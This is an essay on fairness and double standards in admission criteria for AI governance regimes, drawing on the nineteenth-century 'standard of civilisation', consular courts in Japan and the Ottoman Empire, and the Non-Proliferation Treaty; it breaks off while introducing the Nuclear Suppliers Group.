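# Fairness and double standards in criteria for admitting AI developers to governance regimes

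## What admission criteria are, and when a standard is double

An admission criterion is a condition that a state or company must meet before it can join a governance regime, obtain a certificate under it or take part in its decisions. Regimes for artificial intelligence (AI) include treaties, intergovernmental organisations, licensing laws and industry schemes. Their criteria apply to AI developers (the companies and public bodies that build advanced AI models) or, where a regime admits only states, to the states answerable for those developers. A double standard exists when the people applying a criterion treat parties differently although the parties do not differ in any way relevant to the criterion's purpose. Applicants (states or companies seeking admission) are usually the ones who allege a double standard, and they direct the complaint at incumbents (the parties already inside), who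 often helped to write the criteria.

Entry rules in AI governance vary widely. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified fifteen international instruments and institutions by their entry rules. Four are open to every state. Four apply a values test, which is a criterion about a state's political system or commitments, such as democracy or human rights, rather than its AI. The other seven select by region, by capability or as clubs. The organization itself is a Chinese initiative, and its proposed design had no values test. According to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), 29 states founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and nine more had joined about a month later.

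### Entry, accreditation and standing

Admission can grant three different things, and a party may hold one of them without the others.

Entry to a governance regime means either membership of a body or permission to operate. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, cite a Reuters report that a draft US State Department letter would exclude from a US-led AI coalition any country that also signs up to China's framework.

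Accreditation is a certificate that its holder meets a set of requirements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that certified AI developers gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, a protection that the certifying body could revoke. (People who work in standards use the word more narrowly, for the approval of the certifiers themselves.)

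Standing means having a say in making and applying the rules. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting AI standards.

The distinction matters because a regime can admit members even-handedly and still give some of them more standing than others. For example, an organisation may admit every state but leave the drafting to a few of them.

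Some criteria apply to companies and others to the states behind them. A company runs the training and holds the test results, so a criterion about the safety of a particular model has to apply to the company, directly or indirectly. But states have the regulators, courts and customs controls. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes an international organisation that would certify state jurisdictions, not firms or AI projects. It would check whether a state had written the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Other states could then refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

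Trager and colleagues model their proposal on the UN agencies that audit national oversight of aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering. The arrangement is particularly attractive to states with leading laboratories because domestic regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with the companies, which lowers the risk that an inspection leaks technical secrets. Smaller states may have no capable regulator, so they could ask the international organisation to monitor firms directly.

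Certifying states can be unfair to companies. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States, including the careful ones. AI developers would face the same risk under a jurisdictional scheme. Of two companies with identical safety practices, one could be admitted and the other excluded because they are based in different jurisdictions.

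### Even application, stated formally

Give each party x a score s(x) for how far it meets the criterion, and let t be the threshold. Application is even when, for every party, incumbents included:

x is inside if and only if s(x) ≥ t

The "if" rules out refusing a party that passes, and the "only if" rules out keeping one that fails. The measure s and the threshold t must both be the same for everyone, so a constant threshold is not enough if the regime measures some parties more harshly.

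Some real criteria come close to this form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries in tiers. To reach the top tier on cross-border cooperation and enforcement, a country must meet all six listed conditions, so the score is the number of conditions met and t is 6. For the tier below, a country must meet at least one of two particular conditions, so the score depends on which conditions it meets, not how many.

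Statisticians who study discrimination use much the same definition. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) uses the example of police searches, where officers discriminate against a group if they search its members at a lower threshold of suspicion than they apply to others. The equivalent in admission is a lower pass mark for incumbents than for applicants.

An uneven pass mark is a double standard only if no relevant difference explains it. The idea descends from a maxim usually credited to Aristotle, "treat like cases as like", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) identifies the crucial question as which respects are relevant when judging whether cases are alike. In an example from *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a paper on equality before the law, a court gives people who have some property P prison terms 25% longer than everyone else's.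 The court treats people unequally if P is having certain parents, but not if P is premeditation and premeditation merits the longer term. The prison terms are the same in both versions, so comparing them cannot show whether the court treated people unequally.

A regulator that demands tighter security from a developer whose model can help design pathogens than from one whose model cannot is responding to a difference in danger. If it demands tighter security because a developer applied late, it needs a further reason to think that applying late is relevant to security.

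Critics have long objected that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty because it doesn't specify which similarities and differences are relevant. Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalise the maxim in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?* and reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that it decides far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. That is a reason to use the maxim to locate a dispute rather than to settle it. The maxim does help establish who owes an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a presumption of equality, which places the burden of proof on whoever favours unequal shares. Philosophers developed that presumption for citizens dividing goods within one community, so applying it to states and companies is an analogy. Still, it seems reasonable to ask an incumbent that fails a criterion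 but remains in the regime to name the difference that excuses it.

The self-application test puts this request into practice by applying a criterion to those who wrote it, with the same evidence and threshold. An author who fails the criterion but remains a member must either point to a relevant difference or admit that the standard is double.

### Hypocrisy and openly unequal duties

People often use "double standard" and "hypocrisy" as synonyms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two traditions of thought about hypocrisy, one centred on pretence and the other on exempting oneself from standards one applies to others. The second overlaps with the idea of a double standard, but the first need not. O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, define hypocrisy minimally as a mismatch between what people say, especially about what others should do, and what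 they do themselves. They list double standards as one possible explanation, alongside lying, self-deception and weakness of will.

Hypocrisy and double standards can each occur without the other. Suppose a company campaigns for outside testing of every frontier model (a model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) and then skips the tests for its own models. The company is hypocritical, but if the regime expels it as it would expel anyone else, the regime has applied its standard evenly. Officials who have never preached anything can still apply a double standard by keeping incumbents that fail a criterion while turning away applicants that fail it. An incumbent's failure also doesn't show that the criterion is a bad one, since, as O'Brien and Whelan stress, hypocrisy is little evidence about the merits of what the hypocrite recommends.

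Openly unequal roles are a separate issue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names the United States and China as the initial members of its governing council, on the ground that any AI agreement depends on their participation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, guarantees board seats to the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in atomic energy technology. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. They accept that giving some parties extra influence can make a regime less equitable and legitimate, but argue that powerful states may otherwise stay out.

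Anyone can read a published rule that treats parties differently and dispute the reason for it, which they can't do with a quiet exemption. But a public reason can still be a bad one, as when apartheid South Africa wrote its racial distinctions into law. The test is still whether the stated difference is relevant to the rule's purpose. For example, a state with an advanced nuclear industry has expertise that is useful in writing nuclear rules, but that is no obvious reason to exempt its own reactors from inspection.

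### Where inequality enters

Unequal treatment can enter through the text of the criterion, the evidence demanded, the judgement made or the consequence of failing. In the formula, the text sets the threshold t and the parties to whom it applies. The evidence and judgement together determine s(x), and the consequence follows when s(x) falls below t.

Unequal treatment is easiest to find in the text of the criteria. Drafters can exempt named parties, choose a start date that suits existing members, or require a quality that some candidates already have. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI, for example, defined it around human rights and the shared democratic values of its members. Guey and colleagues read this to mean that a state joins because it already holds a particular commitment. Numerical thresholds also separate developers. Trager and colleagues sketch a licence for models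 whose training takes more than some amount of computation, such as 10^24 arithmetic operations, and changing that figure changes which developers need a licence.

Two parties can also face the same written criterion but different demands for proof. The sociologist Martha Foschi (2006), in *On the Application-Files Design for the Study of Competence and Double Standards*, treats a standard as strict or lenient according to the number and type of performances it requires. AI regimes can choose from many kinds of proof. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a scale of intrusiveness that runs from self-reporting, through audits of national regulation, to inspections of large data centres. Inspectors will probably find security faults that a developer's signed statement would leave out, so a developer that has to admit inspectors will fail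 more often than an equally secure one that only submits a statement.

Vague criteria leave room for judgement. Foschi, Ndobo and Faure (2019), in *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence*, found that a specific question about competence often restrains double standards, while a broad one about "suitability" is more likely to allow them. They studied assessments of people's performances, so their work applies only indirectly to AI regimes, but vague criteria are easy to find there too. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a core group of leading countries, with major AI companies as observers, and concedes that deciding who counts as "AI-leading" is not straightforward. It suggests weighing technological capability, research infrastructure, governance experience and geographical diversity. Without fixed weights, an assessor could admit one candidate for its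 research infrastructure and refuse another for its limited governance experience.

The penalty for failing may depend on who imposes it. The International Maritime Organization audits states but has no enforcement powers, so other states act on its findings by detaining ships or refusing them entry to port. States also decide bilaterally to stop flights, as the United Kingdom did in 2015 when it halted all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a charter flight from there crashed. A small country loses far more by shutting out a large market than the large market loses by shutting it out, so identical findings can lead to very different penalties. Trager and colleagues would reduce this problem for AI by certifying only states that write the trade restrictions into their own law, which would make enforcement the default. They acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few key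 markets left. Officials can soften the penalty more directly with a waiver, which excuses one named party from a criterion that still applies to others.

### The tolerance gap

The tolerance gap measures inequality in consequences. It is the share of failing incumbents that a regime keeps, minus the share of failing applicants that it admits. It ranges from −1, where the regime removes every failing incumbent and admits every failing applicant, to 1, where it keeps every failing incumbent and rejects every failing applicant.

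In an invented example, ten incumbents and ten applicants take the same safety test, with a pass mark of 70 out of 100, and four in each group fail. The regime keeps all four failing incumbents and refuses all four failing applicants. The share of failing developers allowed in is therefore 4/4 for incumbents and 0/4 for applicants, so the tolerance gap is 1 − 0 = 1. Although the groups performed equally well, the regime includes all ten incumbents and only six of the applicants.

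The measure counts only the parties that fail because comparing overall outcomes between groups can mislead. If one incumbent had failed instead of four, and the regime had excluded everyone below the mark, nine incumbents and six applicants would be inside even though the same rule applied to both groups. This problem is well known in research on lending. In an example from *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, compared with 64% in the other, only because risk is distributed differently within the two groups. Comparing repayment rates would wrongly suggest that the lender had held the first group to a stricter standard. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also discusses this problem, which is called infra-marginality.

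The tolerance gap can still mislead in the same way. Suppose the four failing incumbents in the invented example had each scored 65, the four failing applicants had each scored 50, and officials had admitted anyone above an unpublished threshold of 60. The gap would still be 1, even though officials had applied the same threshold to everyone. An investigator therefore needs the scores as well as the outcomes. Small groups also call for caution, because when only four members of a group fail, one decision changes the share of them admitted by 25 percentage points.

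A gap of 0 can be just as misleading. Suppose, still in the invented case, that the incumbents replace the safety test with a new criterion: a developer must have had a published safety policy for three years. Nine of them have one. The tenth does not, and the regime expels it. Six of the ten applicants are too young to qualify, and the regime refuses them all. The gap is now 0/1 − 0/6 = 0, and everyone inside meets the threshold. Yet at least three of the nine remaining incumbents failed the old safety test. (Had all ten incumbents met the new criterion, there would be no failing incumbents to count and the gap would be undefined.)

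The self-application test does not reveal the unfairness here either, because those who wrote the criterion meet it. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen on the general point that equality before the law requires officials to apply the law as it is meant to be applied, "regardless of whether this order is just or unjust". Detecting the unfairness requires returning to the criterion's purpose and asking whether three years of published policy predict safe models as well as the old test did. It also helps to know whether the incumbents had seen their results before they chose. A criterion is not suspect merely because its authors already meet it, since the parties that have worked longest on a problem may well have the best practices. The same question arose for whole countries under the nineteenth-century "standard of civilisation", which European jurists modelled largely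 on the institutions of their own states.

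## The nineteenth-century standard of civilisation

Nineteenth-century European jurists thought of international law as the law of a "family of nations", and a state outside the family could not claim full rights under it. The standard of civilisation was the set of conditions an outsider had to meet to join. James Lorimer, a Scottish jurist writing in 1883, divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples. Civilised states had full recognition. The Ottoman Empire, Persia, China and Japan counted as barbarous or "semi-civilised" and had only partial recognition, with limited legal rights. Peoples classed as savage had no legal personality, and European powers treated their land as open to colonisation. According to Ünyılmaz's study of the Ottoman case, *Avrupa Uygarlık Eşiğinde Bâbıâli* (2019), jurists of the period broadly agreed on this ranking, though their labels differed.

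Nobody ever codified the conditions, as *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* notes. In 1984 the scholar Gerrit Gong reconstructed five requirements from European practice. Prott's *The Standard of 'Civilization'* (1987), a review of Gong's book, gives them in full. A civilised state had to:

- protect life, dignity, property and the freedom to travel, trade and worship, especially for foreigners
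- run a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and have some capacity to defend itself
- obey international law, including the laws of war, and maintain courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike
- keep permanent channels open for diplomacy
- follow the accepted customs of "civilised" society, which ruled out slavery, polygamy and suttee (the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre)

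Some of the requirements are easy to check, such as having embassies and published law codes. But "reasonably efficient" has no obvious cut-off, and Gong points out that the demand to follow civilised customs was circular, because the members' own customs defined "civilised". The legal historian Martti Koskenniemi doubts that a consistent list ever existed. Ünyılmaz reports his view that Europeans bargained over every privilege and granted status only in return for something. If so, the threshold was whatever the two sides had last agreed.

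### Foreign courts and fixed tariffs

A state that fell short of the standard had to accept treaties on unequal terms. Townsend Harris, the first American consul in Japan, negotiated one in 1858. It placed Americans in Japan under American jurisdiction, restricted Japan's freedom to set tariffs, and entitled the United States to any privilege that Japan later gave another country, with no matching entitlement for Japan. *The 'standard of civilization' in international law* (Shahabuddin, 2019) recounts that Harris often cited the law of nations to support his demands, and that his Japanese counterparts hardly knew what he was referring to. Britain had taken similar terms from China in the 1840s by threatening to bombard Nanking. The Ottoman equivalents, known as capitulations, began as privileges that sultans granted voluntarily to foreign merchants, and European states later turned them into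 treaty obligations.

Under these arrangements, a Westerner accused of a crime went before a court of his own country, usually run by its consul. Kayaoglu, in *Legal Imperialism*, counts 44 Western courts in Japan's treaty ports in the mid-1880s, and 62 British, American and French courts in China in about 1926. A country could escape these arrangements only when its own courts and administration met European minimum requirements. The governments that held the privileges also decided whether the country had met those requirements.

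### Japan, 1858 to 1899

In the 1870s Japan's government at first asked the powers only to correct the worst abuses of the consular courts, and offered to open parts of the interior to foreigners in return, but the talks broke down. In January 1882 the ministers of twelve treaty powers met in Tokyo, where Japan proposed to end foreign jurisdiction within five years. Foreign judges would sit in Japanese courts during the transition, and Japan would open the whole country to foreigners in exchange.

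A tentative agreement in 1887 required Japan to appoint foreign judges and prosecutors and to compile a Western-style legal code, as the historian Kaoru Iokibe explains in *Japan since the Meiji Restoration (1)* (2018). The government also promised to submit its codes to the powers for approval, according to American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan*. The powers that benefited from the old system would therefore have judged Japan's legal codes, but a public backlash forced the government to withdraw.

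Japan then negotiated with the powers one at a time. In February 1889 the American minister signed a treaty that would have ended US consular courts in five years, but Secretary of State James G. Blaine never sent it to the Senate. In 1890 Britain agreed to revise its treaty on condition that its courts stay for another five years and that the new Japanese codes operate satisfactorily for one year before that period ended.

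The two governments signed the *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* in London on 16 July 1894. It provided for Japanese courts to take over all British jurisdiction in Japan after at least five years, once Japan had given a year's notice. In a note of the same day, printed in the Hongkong Government Gazette as *Exchange of Notes*, the Japanese minister promised not to give notice until the remaining codes were in force. The codes would therefore run for at least a year before British courts closed, much as Britain had asked in 1890. But the condition no longer included the word "satisfactory". Japan now had to show that its codes were in force, which anyone could verify, and no longer needed Britain to approve of how they worked.

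The treaty took effect on 17 July 1899, according to UK Parliament's record of the *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*. It did not make the two countries fully equal. An annex fixed Japan's duties on listed British goods at between 5% and 15% for the life of the treaty. In July 1910, as soon as the terms allowed, Japan gave notice to end the treaty, so it did not regain until 1911 the control over tariffs that it had lost in 1858. The treaty also gave the subjects of each country the right to live and travel in the other's territory, but it did not apply to India, Canada, New Zealand, the Australian colonies and several other British possessions unless they chose to join. The United States objected to the same reciprocal right and signed its own treaty in November 1894 only after Japan accepted an exception for laws on labour and immigration.

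### The Ottoman Empire, 1856 to 1923

The Ottoman Empire was formally admitted much earlier. In Article VII of the *Treaty of Paris*, which ended the Crimean War in 1856, the rulers of Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declared the Ottoman government "admitted to participate in the advantages of the Public Law" of Europe. They also promised to respect the empire's independence and territory.

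Shortly before the European powers admitted the Ottoman Empire, the sultan issued a reform edict that promised equal treatment to his non-Muslim subjects. Davison (1963), in *Reform in the Ottoman Empire, 1856-1876*, calls the edict "essentially made in Europe", although the sultan proclaimed it as his own spontaneous act. The powers had therefore helped to write the edict they relied on as evidence for admitting the empire.

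The capitulations continued after the Ottoman Empire was admitted to the public law of Europe. Britain alone had 66 courts in the empire in 1900, by Kayaoglu's figures. In July 1905, half a century after admission, a bomb meant for the sultan killed 26 people. A Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only a Belgian consular court could try a Belgian, and the Ottoman government eventually released him.

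Historians and lawyers still disagree about what Article VII meant. Nineteenth-century jurists such as Johann Caspar Bluntschli took it as the moment when international law stopped applying only to Christian states. Gong sees it as a temporary measure to preserve the balance of power against Russia. He adds that the standard of civilisation became a test of membership only towards the end of the century, so the powers could hardly have applied it in 1856. Others argue that Ottomans and Europeans had shared a body of treaty law for centuries and that the article merely acknowledged it. Later events fit Gong's reading best. The Institute of International Law, a society of leading jurists, was still debating some twenty years after the treaty whether the empire was fit for full legal personality. Lorimer, one of its founders, thought the empire's admission absurd and wanted Europeans to seize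 Istanbul.

Ottoman governments rewrote their laws on continental European models and repeatedly asked for an end to the capitulations. Western governments usually replied that the legal system needed more reform. Nobody had given the empire a definite final condition like the one in Japan's 1894 note. Foreign jurisdiction ended in 1923 through negotiations at Lausanne, after Turkish nationalists had won a war and overturned the previous peace settlement.

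The Ottoman government had therefore been admitted without most of the benefits that admission was supposed to bring. Japan received no grand declaration, but it had a promise with a date and a condition it could meet on its own.

### The standard applied to its authors

The self-application test can start with slavery, which Gong's list treats as uncivilised, because its abolition can be dated. The United States obtained consular jurisdiction in Japan in July 1858 but did not abolish slavery until December 1865. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after helping to admit the Ottomans. Spain kept slavery in Cuba until 1886. Britain does better, since Parliament legislated against slavery in most of the empire in 1833. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848 but did not ban forced labour there until 1946.

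Belgium is a harder case. When it demanded Joris's return, King Leopold II was running the Congo Free State on forced labour, but the Congo was his own possession until Belgium annexed it in 1908. The Belgian government could therefore have said the failure was not its own. A criterion for states can miss conduct by someone closely connected to the state.

None of these countries had to accept foreign courts on its soil. A defender of the system could reasonably object that slavery was beside the point, because consular courts existed to give foreigners a fair trial. But then the powers should also be judged on the quality of their own courts and their treatment of foreigners.

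Their consular courts did poorly at first. European minimum requirements included a judiciary independent of the executive. In the early British consular courts the judge was usually the consul, an executive official who sat alone, and British defendants lacked many of the rights they would have had at home. Kayaoglu notes that the procedures improved over the century. Even so, in October 1886 the British freighter *Normanton* sank off Japan, and its officers and crew escaped in the lifeboats while every Japanese passenger drowned. A British court at Hyogo cleared them of misconduct, although courts in similar cases with European passengers had frequently convicted crews of murder or manslaughter. (After a public outcry, another British court sentenced the captain to three months in prison.)

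In 1882 the United States barred Chinese labourers from entering. In 1885 white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed at least 28 Chinese workers, and a grand jury indicted nobody. Congress paid compensation, but China gained no right to hold trials in Wyoming. In 1901 Australia adopted its White Australia Policy, which restricted non-white immigration.

Latin America is stronger evidence of a double standard than the incumbents' own failures, which could still be consistent with even treatment if their courts were generally much better than those of China or Japan. Kayaoglu argues that legal and economic conditions in Latin America in the mid-nineteenth century resembled those in Asia. Foreign residents made the same complaints about lawlessness and local injustice, and those in Uruguay asked for consular jurisdiction, but the powers never imposed it in the region. The closest they came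 was a short-lived commission in Uruguay in 1857, set up to hear claims by British and French subjects, with two Uruguayan members, one French member and one British member.

Kayaoglu concludes that the powers' treatment of a state depended on whether it counted as Western. Military weakness doesn't explain the pattern, since the powers also spared the weaker European states, and small countries such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland held court privileges in the Ottoman Empire or China. The argument depends on how similar the Latin American and Asian legal systems were, which is difficult to measure. But if they were even roughly comparable, the powers treated similar cases differently for a reason that had little to do with fair trials.

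### The racial equality proposal of 1919

By the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Japan had regained control of its courts and tariffs and sat among the principal victorious powers, but its people still faced discriminatory laws in California, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Many Japanese also feared that the proposed League of Nations would preserve the dominance of the war's Euro-American victors. 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations and Japan* (2021) describes this fear as the overwhelming response in the Japanese press. Konoe Fumimaro, a young aristocrat who later became prime minister, also expressed it.

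Japan proposed that League members treat one another's nationals equally in law and in fact, whatever their race or nationality. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *History of the racial equality clause in international law* points out that the proposal concerned relations between nations and would not have created a broad individual right to equality. Japan later reduced it to an endorsement of the "equality of nations", as a 1919 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past shows. Japan could also be challenged on whether it applied the principle itself, having annexed Korea in 1910. China supported the amendment even though it was protesting against Japanese imperialism at the time.

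The commission drafting the League's Covenant voted on Japan's amendment on 11 April 1919. The Carnegie Council (2019) gives the count as seven of eleven powers in favour, while most histories give 11 of 17 delegates. Either way, nearly two-thirds supported Japan. President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that the amendment had failed because the vote was not unanimous. He had let other matters through without unanimity, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster.

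Wilson's motives are fairly clear. He wanted a League above almost everything else and did not want a dispute over the clause to endanger it. The Australian prime minister, William Morris Hughes, had persuaded the British delegation to oppose the clause, which Britain feared would mean free immigration into its dominions. A chairman might reasonably require unanimity for a founding principle that some members could not accept at home. But to be even-handed, he would have had to announce the rule before the vote and apply it to every principle of similar importance. Japan had been admitted and could vote by then, but its vote counted for less because the chairman could raise the threshold after seeing the result.

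### A barrier or a route to equality

Gong accepts membership standards in principle. E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* quotes him comparing international society to a club and observing that any society distinguishes those it will invite from those it won't. He objects that this club defined its standards by its own habits, so China, Japan and Siam had to compromise or surrender their own ideas of civilisation to join. He suggests two modern successors to the standard of civilisation, human rights and a standard of "modernity" based on technology and living standards. The Statute of the International Court of Justice still refers to principles of law recognised by "civilized nations".

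Antony Anghie, a historian of international law, gives more weight to force. In *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, an essay for the Berlin arts centre HKW, he treats Japan's naval victory over Russia at Tsushima in 1905 as crucial to its acceptance. He repeats a bitter remark credited to a Japanese diplomat, that Europeans accepted the Japanese as "civilized men" as soon as Japan had matched them in "scientific butchery". But Britain agreed to give up its courts in Japan in 1894, before Japan had defeated China, and closed them in 1899, before Tsushima. Legal reform therefore probably did more to end foreign jurisdiction, while military success did more to make Japan a great power. Anghie also argues that the structure of the standard survived after the phrase fell out of use, for example in the "good governance" programmes of powerful international institutions.

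Some scholars think the standard was more than a pretext. In the view Ünyılmaz summarises, it was flexible but contained an objective minimum: a government able to keep binding commitments and willing to protect foreigners' lives, liberty and property. A state can work towards such a minimum and then insist that the powers apply the standard they stated, as Japan did. Shahabuddin finds that Japanese scholars adopted the European standard for practical purposes of this kind.

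Kayaoglu's list of British consular jurisdictions gives some idea of how often the route worked. Britain had courts in 16 countries or territories. In five of them (Japan, Turkey, Iran, Thailand and China), the courts ended through negotiation, between 1899 and 1943. In the other eleven, they ended because a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate. Not all of the eleven attempted comparable legal reforms, so 5 in 16 isn't a pass rate. But outsiders lost their independence more often than they negotiated equality, and China needed 110 years to do so.

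One applicant's success did not make the standard fairer for the next. After Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners at home, it imposed its own jurisdiction over Japanese citizens in China and Korea. It also occupied Korea, one of Kayaoglu's eleven cases. Shahabuddin describes how Japanese thinkers used "civilisation" to justify ruling their neighbours.

In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson distinguishes legalised hegemony, in which great powers hold special rights because of their strength, from anti-pluralism, in which states lose rights because of their internal character or conduct. The standard of civilisation was anti-pluralist. The values tests of some AI bodies take the same form, though failing one harms a state far less than foreign courts did. The settlement of 1919 also involved a good deal of legalised hegemony. The great powers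 gave themselves permanent seats on the League's Council and required Poland and other new or enlarged states to sign treaties protecting minorities, without accepting the same obligations themselves.

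## Exemptions for founders and extra conditions for newcomers

Half a century after the minority treaties, the founders of the nuclear regime exempted themselves from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. The ban does not apply to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

### The cut-off date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; full text published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA) opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months earlier. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Japan could rewrite its legal codes to try to meet the standard of civilisation,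 but no later nuclear test can make a country a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's definition.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states acquire them. The non-nuclear states promise not to make or receive them, and they must accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require inspections of the nuclear-weapon states, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

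Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with reactors and a promise that their unequal status would end. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

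The drafters defined the non-nuclear states' side of this bargain much more precisely than the nuclear-weapon states' side. Under the treaty text published by UNODA, a non-nuclear state that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement, which had to take effect within another eighteen months. Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline or target number of warheads and does not provide for inspectors. Amending it would take a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, so any of the five can block a change. The non-nuclear states had some leverage at first, because the parties had to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. They gave that up in 1995, when the parties extended it indefinitely.

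India never accepted the bargain, and was one of 21 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, according to the roll call printed by the IAEA. France, which the treaty favoured, also abstained. India carried out its first nuclear explosion in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. In *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Hibbs (2024) explains that both countries stayed out for national security reasons, but that their nuclear leaders also see the treaty as discrimination by rich states with the technology against poor states without it. The cut-off date is part of the complaint. France and China kept their weapons when they joined in 1992, after more than two decades outside, but India and Pakistan would have to give theirs up to join. In September 2026 India was still calling for disarmament that is "universal,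 non-discriminatory and verifiable" (Prokerala, *India reaffirms commitment to nuclear weapons-free world at UN meeting*, 2026).

A fixed date prevents a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons from rewarding countries that acquire them. If the treaty recognised any country that tested a weapon, India would have qualified in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. This is a good reason to close the list, but it doesn't justify letting the five countries on it keep their weapons indefinitely. The treaty's defenders have to rely on Article VI for that.

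Whether the nuclear states have kept their side of the bargain is disputed. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. Campaigners cited that opinion at the treaty's 2026 review conference in ICAN's *NGO Statement* (2026). The nuclear states can point to large cuts. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 there were 12,241, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures quoted in L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* (2026).

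However, Article VI requires negotiations, and the recent record on those is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. At the review conference that spring, the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up after four drafts of a final document. According to L'Orient Today, the last draft no longer called on the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a successor to New START. It also no longer mentioned North Korea or Iran's "non-compliance", so the nuclear powers were not the only ones to escape criticism. The two previous conferences had also failed, after opposition from the United States and others in 2015 and from Russia in 2022. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that a coalition of non-nuclear states also complained of a "retreat from long-standing commitments to nuclear testing moratoria". The nuclear states can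 reasonably claim credit for the earlier cuts, but it is hard to see how they are meeting the duty to negotiate now.

### Nye and Tannenwald on nuclear inequality

The American political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, defended the treaty in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985). He accepted that it discriminates but thought states without nuclear weapons could still reasonably agree to it, because the realistic alternative was a world with more nuclear states and a higher risk of nuclear war, in which they would be less safe too. Their agreement depended on the nuclear states reserving their weapons for defence, taking care to reduce the risk of their use and trying to rely on them less over time.

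Nina Tannenwald, also a political scientist, puts more weight on the promise to disarm. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), she treats the inequality as part of a bargain in which the nuclear states owed progress towards disarmament. On this view, nuclear states that disarm slowly are failing to keep their side of the bargain, even if the treaty has made the world safer. She also considers how perceived unfairness affects the regime, since states that feel cheated are less willing to accept new restrictions.

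The two views lead to different conclusions if nuclear weapons stop spreading but disarmament stops too. Nye's main reason for accepting the inequality would still hold, but Tannenwald's non-nuclear states would have a strong complaint. The world is fairly close to that situation. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2025 only nine had them. This is the outcome Nye hoped for, though the treaty wasn't the only cause, because American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back.

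Tannenwald's concern also has support. Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any additions to the country's obligations under the treaty until the nuclear states had made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has declined to sign the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement. So the inequality may be tolerable enough to keep states in the treaty but still make the treaty difficult to improve. Nye's argument also relies on the agreement of the states that joined, which makes it harder to apply to India, which never did.

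### A waiver for one country

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports and decide by consensus. Seven states founded it in 1975 in response to India's nuclear explosion the year before. India had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both provided for peaceful purposes.

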